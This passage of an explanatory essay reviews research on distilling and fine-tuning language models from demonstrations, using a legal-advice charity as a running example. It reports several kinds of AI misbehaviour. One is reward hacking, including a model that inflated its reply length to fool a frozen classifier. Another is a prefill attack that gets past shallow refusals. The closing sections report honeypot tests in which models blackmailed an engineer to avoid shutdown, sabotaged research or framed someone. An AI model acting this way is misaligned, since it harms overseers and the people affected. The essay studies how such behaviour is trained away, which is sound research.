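Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory on small models. The first task was to add 31 digits modulo 7, writing down the running total after each. The teacher was a network that did this almost perfectly. To make it noisy, the researchers replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time. After the first wrong total, everything the teacher wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of its worked solutions were entirely correct.

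The experiments compared cloning, standard on-policy distillation and a practical version of NAIL. This version differs from standard distillation in that the student picks its most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) instead of sampling.

| Method | Who writes the text | Perfect teacher | 20% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Teacher | Learned fastest | Failed |
| Standard, forward KL | Student, sampling | Stayed near chance | Failed |
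| Standard, reverse KL | Student, sampling | Learned slowly | Failed |
| NAIL, forward KL | Student, greedy | Learned quickly | Perfect accuracy |
| NAIL, reverse KL | Student, greedy | Learned slowly | Perfect accuracy |

Cloning performed best when the teacher was perfect, as Foster and colleagues' theory predicts. When the teacher was noisy, standard on-policy distillation failed as completely as cloning, so feedback on the student's own text was not enough by itself.

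Much of this is due to the experiment's design, in which the teacher's feedback became random whenever the student's text contained an earlier mistake, even at 0% noise. A student that samples makes such mistakes more often than a greedy one. A real teacher can usually say something useful about a flawed draft, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm of sampling. In further runs, NAIL tolerated a little sampling but did much worse with a lot of it when the teacher was noisy. At some intermediate lengths, slight noise helped cloning, perhaps because it exposed the learner to some unusual states.

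The second experiment used GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The teacher was Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and the student was Gemma 3 with 270 million. Sriraman and colleagues varied the noise by changing the teacher's temperature, a setting that flattens its probabilities as it increases. At temperature 1, the teacher solved 59.9% of the test problems. At temperature 4, it often produced random characters and solved none.

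The student began at 9.1%. With the teacher at temperature 1, the forward-KL versions of on-policy training reached roughly 40%, the reverse-KL versions finished slightly lower, and cloning did much worse. Cloning from a clean teacher had done best on the addition task, and Sriraman and colleagues suggest that here the student probably couldn't represent its teacher. With the teacher at temperature 4, cloning and standard distillation fell to zero, while the reverse-KL version of NAIL still improved on the untrained student. In their main discussion they count the forward-KL version as a failure in this setting, but in their appendix they count it as a success.

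A teacher that produces no correct solutions at a high temperature can still teach, because raising the temperature does not change how it ranks the possible next tokens. It writes nonsense because small chances of a bad token add up over a long solution, but its scores at each step still favor better tokens over worse ones. Noise that changed the ranking would be much harder to overcome.

### When the student's text misleads the training

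*Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (October 2026) shows that when students can't match their teacher, optimizing the usual objectives can select the wrong student, even if the teacher is perfect.

Suppose training must select one of two assistants. Assistant A nearly always opens by asking for the missing facts, but when it does open with "Yes", it continues terribly. Assistant B opens with "Yes" half the time and continues tolerably. A is clearly better in use. But if B writes the training text, half of the replies begin with "Yes", and A looks worse on those replies. Training then keeps B, which writes the next batch, and B is selected again. In the two-policy example behind this result, a bad initial choice persists for many rounds. A real network might escape, because it can often improve what it writes after "Yes" without changing how it opens.

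The proposed correction gives less weight to text that a candidate would seldom write. Each partial reply gets the weight

min{1, candidate's probability of reaching it / current student's probability of reaching it}.

If A opens with "Yes" once in 1,000 replies and B half the time, then A's conduct after "Yes" counts with a weight of 0.002. The method also caps the total penalty from any one reply. With both changes, and with the teacher's full probabilities at each step, the learner finds a student whose reverse KL from the teacher is at most a constant times

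B · (L* + log(|Π|/δ) / T).

Here L* is the smallest reverse KL that any candidate achieves, T is the number of replies, δ is the chance of failure, and B measures how unevenly a candidate departs from the teacher. If a candidate matches the teacher exactly in 99% of replies and has a divergence of 50 in the rest, B must be at least 50. No method can remove this factor in general. B can itself depend on length, because limiting the divergence per token guarantees only that B is at most proportional to H. The algorithm also keeps a separate weight for every candidate student, so nobody can run it on a real network as it stands.

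The same guarantee holds for a learner that has only text written by the teacher. Sriraman and colleagues found fixed demonstrations exponentially worse, but they were measuring success against a different target. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, the student aims to match the teacher, including its mistakes, whereas Sriraman and colleagues want the student to do what the teacher would have done without those mistakes. A charity with a reliable teacher may therefore need little interaction, unless its letters rarely show a method the student can use.

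### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task often damages a model's existing abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This matters for alignment because those abilities can include refusing harmful requests. An assistant that learns the adviser's manner from her letters might become more willing to help someone hide assets, although none of the letters encourage this.

Several experiments suggest that on-policy training does less of this damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on one robot task and three language tasks (mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use), using the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 for the language tasks. They trained dozens of models with different settings for both methods, then compared the best trade-offs each method reached between performance on the new task and on a set of older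 ones. As the new skill improved, performance on the older tasks stayed almost unchanged with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with SFT, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in at least two ways: it trains on the model's own text, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A method that samples from the current model and trains only on the correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. A method that learns from right and wrong answers written by others caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Training on the model's own text seems to matter more for limiting forgetting than learning from wrong answers.

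Their explanation is that many different behaviours solve a new task, and on-policy training finds one close to what the model already does. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with phrasing A 60% of the time, correctly with phrasing B 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If training keeps only its correct answers, the model ends up using A 86% of the time and B 14%. The KL divergence from the old model, KL(new‖old), is ln(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If the model instead copies an adviser who always uses B, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3. Both methods make the model answer correctly every time, but copying the adviser produces a divergence over six times as large.

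To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on images of digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it to classify the digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so many different labellings were correct. The divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, while measures of how far its weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71%. When they gave SFT the correct labels closest to what the network already did, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting old ones. SFT can thus cause little forgetting if its examples resemble the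 model's own behaviour.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, then tested their other abilities, including performance on two safety datasets. SFT caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, both on text from a larger Llama model and on correct replies the student had written before training began, so using the student's own text isn't enough if that text is old. Training on fresh text that the student wrote at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting considerably, and is more efficient than generating new text at every step.

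These results are surprising at first, because reverse KL tends to abandon some behaviours. Chen and colleagues examined this with simple bell curves. When the model had a single peak and had to learn a new one, reverse KL did forget slightly more. To learn the new peak to the same degree, it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak, against 0.64 for forward KL. When the model had one peak for old knowledge and a spare one, reverse KL moved the spare peak and left the old one nearly intact, while forward KL lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak. They argue that language models resemble the second case. This is plausible, but two bell curves are a crude approximation of a language model.

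### How firm is the evidence on forgetting?

Later studies dispute both the size of the difference and its cause. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that SFT causes far less forgetting than people think, and notes that some earlier experiments used a fixed training recipe or chose the learning rate only by results on the new task. It cites Lin and colleagues (2026), who found that smaller learning rates reduced forgetting with similar gains on the new task. Chen and colleagues had tried a smaller rate and found that SFT then fell short on the new task, even after ten passes through the data. The comparison in *RL's Razor* is less open to this criticism because it covered many settings, but it used only one language model, of modest size.

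The match between teacher and student also matters. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), demonstrations from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. On GPQA-Diamond, a test outside the training tasks, the Qwen student scored higher after SFT than the models trained with reinforcement learning. These results fit the idea that training on text close to the student's own does less harm.

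The evidence that KL divergence causes forgetting is weaker. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports a case in which reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier skill than SFT did, even though it moved the model's outputs further in KL. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes forgetting to the larger changes that SFT makes to the weights, and suggests that the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes. But weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' digit experiment, so neither explanation fits all the results.

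Most of this work also tested reinforcement learning, which needs a reward, rather than distillation. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) reviews one closer case, in which a teacher model that could see expert demonstrations supervised the student's own outputs without an explicit reward. This also reduced forgetting. A charity that relies on a model's existing safety training therefore has good reason to prefer on-policy feedback, but it should first test how much of the damage a lower learning rate prevents.

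### What the feedback costs

Feedback from a human expert takes a lot of time. If the assistant writes 1,000 drafts of 200 tokens and the adviser spends five seconds on each token, one round takes her about 280 hours, and the next version of the assistant will make different mistakes that need another round. Correcting whole sentences is quicker and more sensible, but it gives feedback on fewer of the states the assistant reaches.

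The questions are also harder than her normal work. She can write a good letter but has little practice in rescuing one that has already promised the client something false. Her error rate may be higher on such drafts than in her own letters, but the theory above assumes the same limit on that rate everywhere. She also can't supply the probabilities that reverse KL needs.

A teacher model avoids most of these drawbacks, though its probabilities can also be unreliable on text unlike anything it would write. But the student learns the teacher's values along with its skill. If the teacher helps one person in twenty to hide assets, a perfect student will do the same, and more feedback won't correct this, because the teacher gives the same answer each time. The charity could try to make a trustworthy teacher by training a larger model on the adviser's letters. That model would then have to judge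 drafts the adviser never saw, and her letters don't determine how it would judge them.

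## Getting more from a fixed set of demonstrations

Suppose the adviser has retired, so the charity can no longer show her the assistant's drafts. It has no teacher model that it trusts, but it still has her letters, and the assistant can write any number of new replies to the questions she answered. Several recent methods use the assistant's replies as examples of what not to write.

### Treating the letters as winners

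Most of these methods share a procedure.

1. The model writes one or more replies to each question in the file.
2. The developers assume that the adviser's letter is better than all of them.
3. They fit a score, s, that ranks the letters above the samples, usually by minimising −ln σ(s(letter) − s(sample)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
4. They train the model to write replies with high scores.

Suppose a client asks, "Should I sign the settlement today?" The adviser's letter is "Dear Ms Jones, not yet. Please send me the agreement first." The assistant's two samples are "Yes, sign today" and "Not yet. Please send me the agreement first." For simplicity, the score depends on only two features, whether a reply asks for the agreement and whether it opens with a greeting. Both weights start at zero, and training takes one step of size 1.

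| Comparison | Change in weight on asking | Change in weight on greeting |
|---|---|---|
| Letter against "Yes, sign today" | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Letter against "Not yet. Please send me the agreement first" | 0 | +0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The comparison with "Yes, sign today" usefully trains the score to favour asking for the agreement. But the other comparison trains it to favour only the greeting, because that sample is as good as the letter and differs from it only in style. "Dear Ms Jones, yes, sign today" now scores 1.0, while the sensible reply without a greeting scores 0.5.

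More letters don't fully solve this. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, note that a sufficiently flexible score ends up ranking replies by

ln(expert's probability / model's probability).

If the adviser greets clients in 90% of her letters and the assistant in 10%, a greeting adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the score. If she asks for missing documents 90% of the time and the assistant 60%, asking adds only about 0.4. The score measures how far the assistant's habits differ from hers, whether or not the difference matters to clients. The error corrects itself if the developers keep refitting the score to fresh samples, because a habit adds nothing once the assistant has it as often as she does.

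Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, warned that naive versions of this procedure invite reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its designers want. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Sun and van der Schaar's remedy was to replace the demonstrations with replies from a model already fine-tuned on them, and to use the model's earlier replies as the losing side of each comparison. Both replies then come from a model, so recognising human text is not enough to tell them apart.

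### DITTO: a handful of examples

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) applied the procedure to fewer than ten demonstrations from one person. Its method, DITTO, starts with a short round of SFT, then repeatedly samples replies and trains on comparisons. It ranks the person's texts above the current model's replies, and those above replies from earlier versions of the model. In each batch, 70% of the comparisons pair a demonstration with a current reply, 20% pair a demonstration with an older reply, and 10% pair replies from two versions of the model.

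DITTO uses direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of fitting a separate score. DPO defines a reply's score as a constant times ln(current model's probability / starting model's probability), so training on a comparison raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's.

Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on Mistral 7B with seven texts from each of 20 authors, and asked GPT-4 which outputs sounded more like the author. They also had 16 people write four example emails each and choose between outputs for new tasks. SPIN, a rival method, also treats demonstrations as the preferred outputs, but its designers designed it for thousands of them.

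| Share of head-to-head comparisons won | 20 authors, judged by GPT-4 | 16 users, judging for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 77% | 69% |
| SFT | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 59% | 52% |
| SPIN | 57% | not tested |

Fresh samples mattered. In a separate test, DITTO's win rate fell from 70% to 57% when it drew all its samples at the start.

These results are encouraging for a charity that wants its assistant to sound like the adviser. A score that focuses on greetings is acceptable when greetings are part of the goal. The results provide less evidence about the quality of advice, because the author test rewarded resemblance. Shaikh and colleagues also prove that DITTO can outperform its demonstrator under certain conditions. But those conditions can't hold if the demonstrator already earns the highest possible average reward, as they assume when they rank her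 first.

### Rewarding what fine-tuning changed

Another approach is to compare two versions of the model. In *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the inputs are a set of demonstrations and a set of prompts, which need no answers. The developers first run SFT, then score any reply y to a prompt x by

r(x, y) = ln [π_SFT(y | x) / π_pretrained(y | x)].

A reply scores well if SFT made it more likely. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains the model on the prompts to raise this score. A charity with few letters but many unanswered questions could use all of those questions as prompts.

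The method extrapolates, in that it pushes the model further in the direction SFT moved it. Suppose the pretrained model asks for missing facts in 20% of its replies, and SFT raises this to 50%, which is exactly how often the adviser asks. Asking now earns ln 2.5, or 0.92, and not asking earns −0.47. If training also subtracts λ times the KL divergence from the SFT model, the best policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · [π_SFT(y | x) / π_pretrained(y | x)]^(1/λ).

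With λ = 0.5, the assistant would ask 94% of the time. This would help if SFT had stopped halfway to the adviser's habits, but here SFT had already matched them. A real run with a low learning rate and few passes, like the one Zhang, Qiu and colleagues used, should stop well short of the 94% optimum.

They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a general instruction dataset, then took the practice prompts from another. The average score over tests of instruction following, mathematics, graduate-level questions and conversation rose from 30.0 after SFT to 32.4. Extending SFT from two passes to six lowered the score to 24.2, so the gain did not come simply from more training. SPIN, which assumes that demonstrations are always better than the model's own samples, reached 28.3. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail.

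Over 60% of the improvement came from the conversation test, AlpacaEval, where another model compares replies. The win rate there rose by 8.6 points, but by only 3.5 after adjusting for length, so longer replies probably explain part of the gain. With Llama 3 8B, instruction-following accuracy rose from 28% to 41%, but accuracy on the graduate-level questions, when the model reasoned before answering, fell from 26% to 18%.

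### A reward for every token

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, give a theoretical reason to look for a reward inside an SFT model. They prove that minimising the log loss is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. For a token a that takes the text from state s to s′,

ln π_SFT(a | s) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s),

where V is the value of a state. The last two terms are potential shaping, which doesn't change the best behaviour, so the model's log-probabilities can themselves serve as a reward for each token.

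This doesn't yet give the model anything to improve. The theory assumes an expert who values variety as well as reward, and on that assumption the policy that maximises this reward is the SFT model itself. Without the allowance for variety, the reward favours short replies, because log-probabilities are never positive and each extra token can only lower the total. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability from a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

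r̂(s, a) = ln π_SFT(a | s) − ln π_halfway(a | s).

Like the reward in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, this one is higher for whatever became more likely during training. It can also locate an error within a reply. Li and colleagues took a correct solution to a problem about a worker who earns 1.2 times her normal rate for overtime, and changed the 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed.

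Li and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning. With GPT-4o as the judge, the resulting models beat SFT alone in 57% to 67% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 55% to 63% on a harder test. SPIN beat SFT in 55% to 59% of comparisons on AlpacaEval and 51% to 55% on the harder test. When Li and colleagues removed the halfway checkpoint from the reward, the resulting models did no better than SFT on average, and usually worse.

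Zhang, Qiu and colleagues had also tried a reward for each token, and their model wrote longer and longer replies. Nearly every token received a reward of at least zero, and nothing marked the right place to stop. They solved this by giving the whole score at the end of the reply. Li and colleagues, however, found that rewards for each token worked better than a single reward at the end. The choice of baseline may explain the difference. A pretrained model is much further from the SFT model than a halfway checkpoint is, so more tokens look like improvements. In both papers the token rewards add up to the reward for the whole reply, so moving the reward to the end changes how the algorithm assigns credit but doesn't remove any incentive to write more.

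### PARED: a reward people can inspect

In PARED, a method by Wiliński and colleagues, the reward depends on only eight numbers that describe each reply: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, five measures of topic, and length. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's replies using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the reply is a demonstration. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep refitting the classifier to the model's latest replies.

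In the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had already received general post-training. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained model's replies with the original model's.

| Win rate against the original model | Without SFT first | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 79.0% |
| DPO, demonstrations against samples | 46.9% | 82.0% |
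| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness alone | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did best as a supplement to SFT, though its margin over DPO was small and the 95% intervals overlap. With only 500 demonstrations, SFT won 57.9% of comparisons and PARED won about 65% from either starting point. For a Gemma model, PARED after SFT won 61.8%, but simply rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness won 75.9%.

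The most useful result comes from a failed variant in which Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and then froze it. The average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier had learned that experts write longer replies, so the model wrote longer ones until the classifier usually rated them as more expert than the experts' own. The win rate fell to 58.1%, well below that of SFT alone. Because the features have names, the researchers could find the cause in the classifier's weights. Refitting the classifier kept replies near 650 tokens. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even with a frozen classifier.

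For the charity, this means someone has to decide in advance which features matter. If none of the eight numbers records whether a letter gets the filing deadline right, PARED can't reward correct deadlines, however careful the adviser was about them.

### Why sampling adds no information

All these methods report gains over SFT from the same demonstrations. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is puzzling with the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on data can increase the information they contain about their source. A reward fitted to the adviser's letters therefore contains no more information about her wishes than the letters do. The assistant can write a million replies and score them all with this reward, but the scores add no information about her wishes because she has judged none of the replies.

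On-policy distillation adds evidence beyond the fixed demonstrations, because the teacher's comments on each draft help show what the teacher would do. PARED's reward also draws on more than the demonstrations, because its helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from Gemma 3 27B, a model about nine times the size of the student.

Swamy and colleagues also prove an exact equivalence for demonstrations. Take a variant of SPIN that raises the log-probability of each demonstration and lowers that of a fresh sample by the same amount. On average, lowering the samples does nothing, because

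Σ π(y) · ∇ln π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the model's parameters. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, their changes cancel, leaving only the SFT update. The methods above avoid this exact cancellation by using a curved loss, samples from older models or a separate reward. They can therefore behave differently from SFT, but the difference doesn't come from extra information about the adviser.

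The inequality limits how much a model can learn from the letters, and SFT may not reach that limit. For instance, Joshi and colleagues' learner succeeded with demonstrations on which maximum likelihood failed. The gains could be real if the extra steps make better use of the same information.

### When checking is simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues looked for the reason in preference data, where the same puzzle arises. Developers can train a policy directly on people's comparisons, or first fit a reward model to them and use it to score the policy's own outputs. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same policy if the reward models and policies can express the same things and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, fitting a reward model first usually works better.

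They reproduced the gap in a task where models summarise online posts. Both routes used DPO, the same starting model and the same human comparisons. In the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model chose the best and worst for the next round of training. This raised the win rate by about 10 to 12 points across a range of dataset sizes.

Several explanations for the gap did not fit well. Both routes took the same number of training steps and had the same penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, so the benefit did not seem to come from the number of samples. The gap remained when all the comparisons came from a narrow source, which is evidence against the idea that reward models make better use of varied data.

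Their preferred explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. They give the example of a maze, where checking a route only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so a few thousand comparisons might train a good checker but only a mediocre writer. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that satisfies the checker. In effect, it searches only among policies that are best under some simple reward, which is a much smaller set than all policies.

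Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways.

- A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task.
- When summaries had to be two words long, writing became about as simple as checking, and the longer route gained only about 1 point.
- When the score counted words shared, in order, with a particular human summary, a checker had to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could simply write it out. The longer route gained nothing.

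The explanation predicted all three results, but the last two could have other causes. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to improve. A reward model can't learn to predict overlap with a summary it has never seen, so it may have failed there because it was a poor checker. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the alternatives.

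### What carries over to demonstrations

The information argument applies fully to the adviser's letters, and the explanation about checking probably applies in part. Learning to check whether a letter asks for the missing facts is easier than learning to write the whole letter, and a checker that had learned this could improve replies to questions the adviser never answered. Swamy and colleagues cite work on learning rewards from demonstrations, including Sun and van der Schaar's, as further support.

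However, in the summary data, people compared outputs from various models and said which was better, so a simple rule that predicted their choices had a fair chance of reflecting quality. With demonstrations, nobody has judged the assistant's replies. The checker only has to tell the adviser's writing from the assistant's, and the simplest way to do that may be to look for a greeting or, as with PARED's frozen classifier, to compare lengths. A preference for simple rules helps in Swamy and colleagues' experiments but can therefore do harm here.

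The charity can reduce this risk by removing greetings before it makes comparisons, leaving length out of the reward, and refitting often. It can also have another qualified adviser mark which of the assistant's replies are already good enough, so that training doesn't treat them as the losing side of a comparison. These marks would add information, and a few hundred of them might help more than another round of sampling.

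## Whether demonstrated good conduct carries over to new situations

However well a training method uses the adviser's letters, visitors to the charity's website will ask questions she never answered. How the assistant replies depends on how it generalizes from her examples. Theory gives little guidance here, so most of the evidence comes from experiments on language models.

### A thousand good examples

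In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and replies. The model became a fluent general assistant and handled many requests unlike those in the examples. They proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and skill in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use with people. Researchers now call this the superficial alignment hypothesis.

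Later work supports part of this. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions and found that the two mostly favoured the same next token and differed largely in stylistic words. A model can pick up a helpful style from 1,000 examples because its pretraining text is full of helpful answers, but that text probably contains far fewer records of an AI agent turning down a chance to cheat. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, cite LIMA for the narrower claim that a small dataset can strongly shape how a model follows instructions.

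If fine-tuning only selects among habits a model already has, the old habits can come back. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ji and colleagues (2025) that models resist further training and revert to tendencies from pretraining. De la Fuente and Conmy saw something similar in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on replies expressing a philosophy of impermanence. That fine-tuning had made the model much less likely to choose murder or data theft in staged scenarios. When De la Fuente and Conmy trained it further on its own answers to harmless, unrelated examples, it lost 88% of the improvement at the worst point. A second version, trained on documents about the philosophy before fine-tuning, lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run, but a charity that later updates its assistant on a task such as appointment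 bookings should still check that the assistant has kept the adviser's caution.

### Safety in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training can act mainly on the first tokens of a reply. A likely reason is that those tokens can account for most of the log loss. Suppose someone asks how to hide assets, and the demonstrated reply is "I can't help with that." If the pretrained model gives "I can't" a probability of 0.01, and the rest a probability of 0.8 given that opening, the opening contributes 4.6 to the loss and the rest only 0.2. Training can then remove nearly all of the loss by changing how the model begins, without changing what it would write after "Sure, first move the money".

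An attacker who can supply those opening words may therefore get the whole plan. A small amount of later fine-tuning can also undo the refusals if it shifts the probabilities of the first few words.

Their remedy is to train the model on examples of recovery. Each example contains a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer, followed by a refusal that the model learns to write. Like DAgger, this covers states that a good expert's own replies never reach, but the developers construct the bad beginnings instead of waiting for the model to produce them. The training makes refusals harder to bypass, but the model still has to recognise that a new kind of request is harmful.

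### Correct conduct in similar scenarios

A larger test of whether good conduct carries over comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2025 it published fictional scenarios in which models from several companies, acting as autonomous agents, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Researchers call such tests honeypots because each gives the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

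Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute Claude 4's failures mainly to a gap in its safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They argue that when the model acted as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

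They first tried the obvious fix, training on similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of them, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge model kept only the transcripts in which the assistant declined the unethical option, leaving about 10,000. SFT on these reduced Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate from 22% to 15% across three honeypot tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime). Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well.

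Next, they gave Claude extra instructions before it wrote each reply in the transcripts, such as to admit uncertainty, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instructions before training, as Meta did when it taught discretion with personal data. The assistant still declined the unethical option in every transcript they kept, but it now spent more of the reply on its ethical obligations. With the best instructions, the misalignment rate fell to about 3%.

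| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, correct conduct with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

"Reasoning" here means the explanation visible in the reply, because the models' private thinking was turned off for these datasets. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, so the number of transcripts does not explain the difference.

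### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The most striking result is in the last row of the table, where 3 million tokens of advice data matched 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit above which automated defences need human approval. Claude declines to choose a number, explains why the operations teams and possibly regulators should be involved, and suggests ways to speed up approval. Nothing in the exchange resembles an AI agent with a chance to blackmail someone.

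Kutasov and colleagues produced the advice in six steps.

1. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, into sections.
2. They generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted a prompt for each situation.
4. Claude revised the prompt, for instance to make the user sound more natural.
5. Claude wrote a reply under instructions that encouraged it to follow the constitution.
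6. Claude reread the whole exchange beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better.

The misalignment rate was 2% without step 4, within the margin of error, and 19% without step 6, barely better than no training. The unrevised replies answered the same kinds of question, so the topic of the advice can't explain the result by itself.

The model trained on advice also did better than those trained on either size of honeypot dataset on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour than the honeypots. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on synthetic honeypots.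 The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

Results for a later model on an outside benchmark are compatible with this. In *AM-Bench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied and gave full reasons in 99.5% of scenarios, compared with 85.4% for Sonnet 4.5. In some of its other replies, Sonnet 4.5 also complied but gave only part of the reasoning.

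### What made the better demonstrations better?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating good behaviour is not enough and that a model must learn why the behaviour makes sense. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the advice set, which the model learned from by ordinary SFT, is also a collection of demonstrations. The set that failed showed correct actions with little explanation, though it did contain some reasoning. In one weak transcript, an assistant that diagnoses faults in ships considers sabotaging a competitor, weighs the effect on its goals at length, and then rejects the idea in a sentence about integrity.

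Unfamiliar text doesn't explain the weak result either. SFT on another model's text often teaches less than hoped, but Claude wrote these transcripts, which Kutasov and colleagues describe as generic on-policy responses. They may even have been too familiar, since a model that already behaves well in 78% of cases has little to learn from a selection of its own good replies. The instructions and the constitution added guidance about what a good reply should contain, and the rewritten replies included some of that guidance in the training data.

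The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. Instructions to act openly and defer to humans probably changed what the assistant proposed to do as well as how it explained itself. Step 6 also revised both the advice and the arguments for it. A cleaner test would keep each recommendation fixed and vary only the explanation.

Still, there is good reason to expect explanations to help, because an action alone doesn't show its purpose. The adviser's referrals to solicitors, for example, came without reasons. If she writes "please see a solicitor, because the court may not accept a late defence", the assistant has some idea of what to do when no solicitor is available. She could easily add such reasons to many of her letters.

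### Stories and documents

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations a model learns in pretraining. Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains a model on generated text in the style of web pages, papers or fiction. These experiments started from pretrained models without safety training, so their rates can't be compared with those in the table.

A model trained on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows the constitution, and then given generic chat training, misbehaved less often in the honeypots than one that had skipped the stories. The stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger collection of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, adding about 12,000 stories that show healthy ways to handle criticism or difficult conversations cut misalignment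 by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological theme matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would work.

Models trained on documents recalled the constitution's contents more accurately, and invented less, than models trained on conversations that contained the same information, though the advantage was smaller when the questions were open-ended. The suggested explanation is that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns from chats how to use them. The trained models may still have been partly reciting what they had learned. They gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", which suggests that they hadn't fully taken on the character they could describe.

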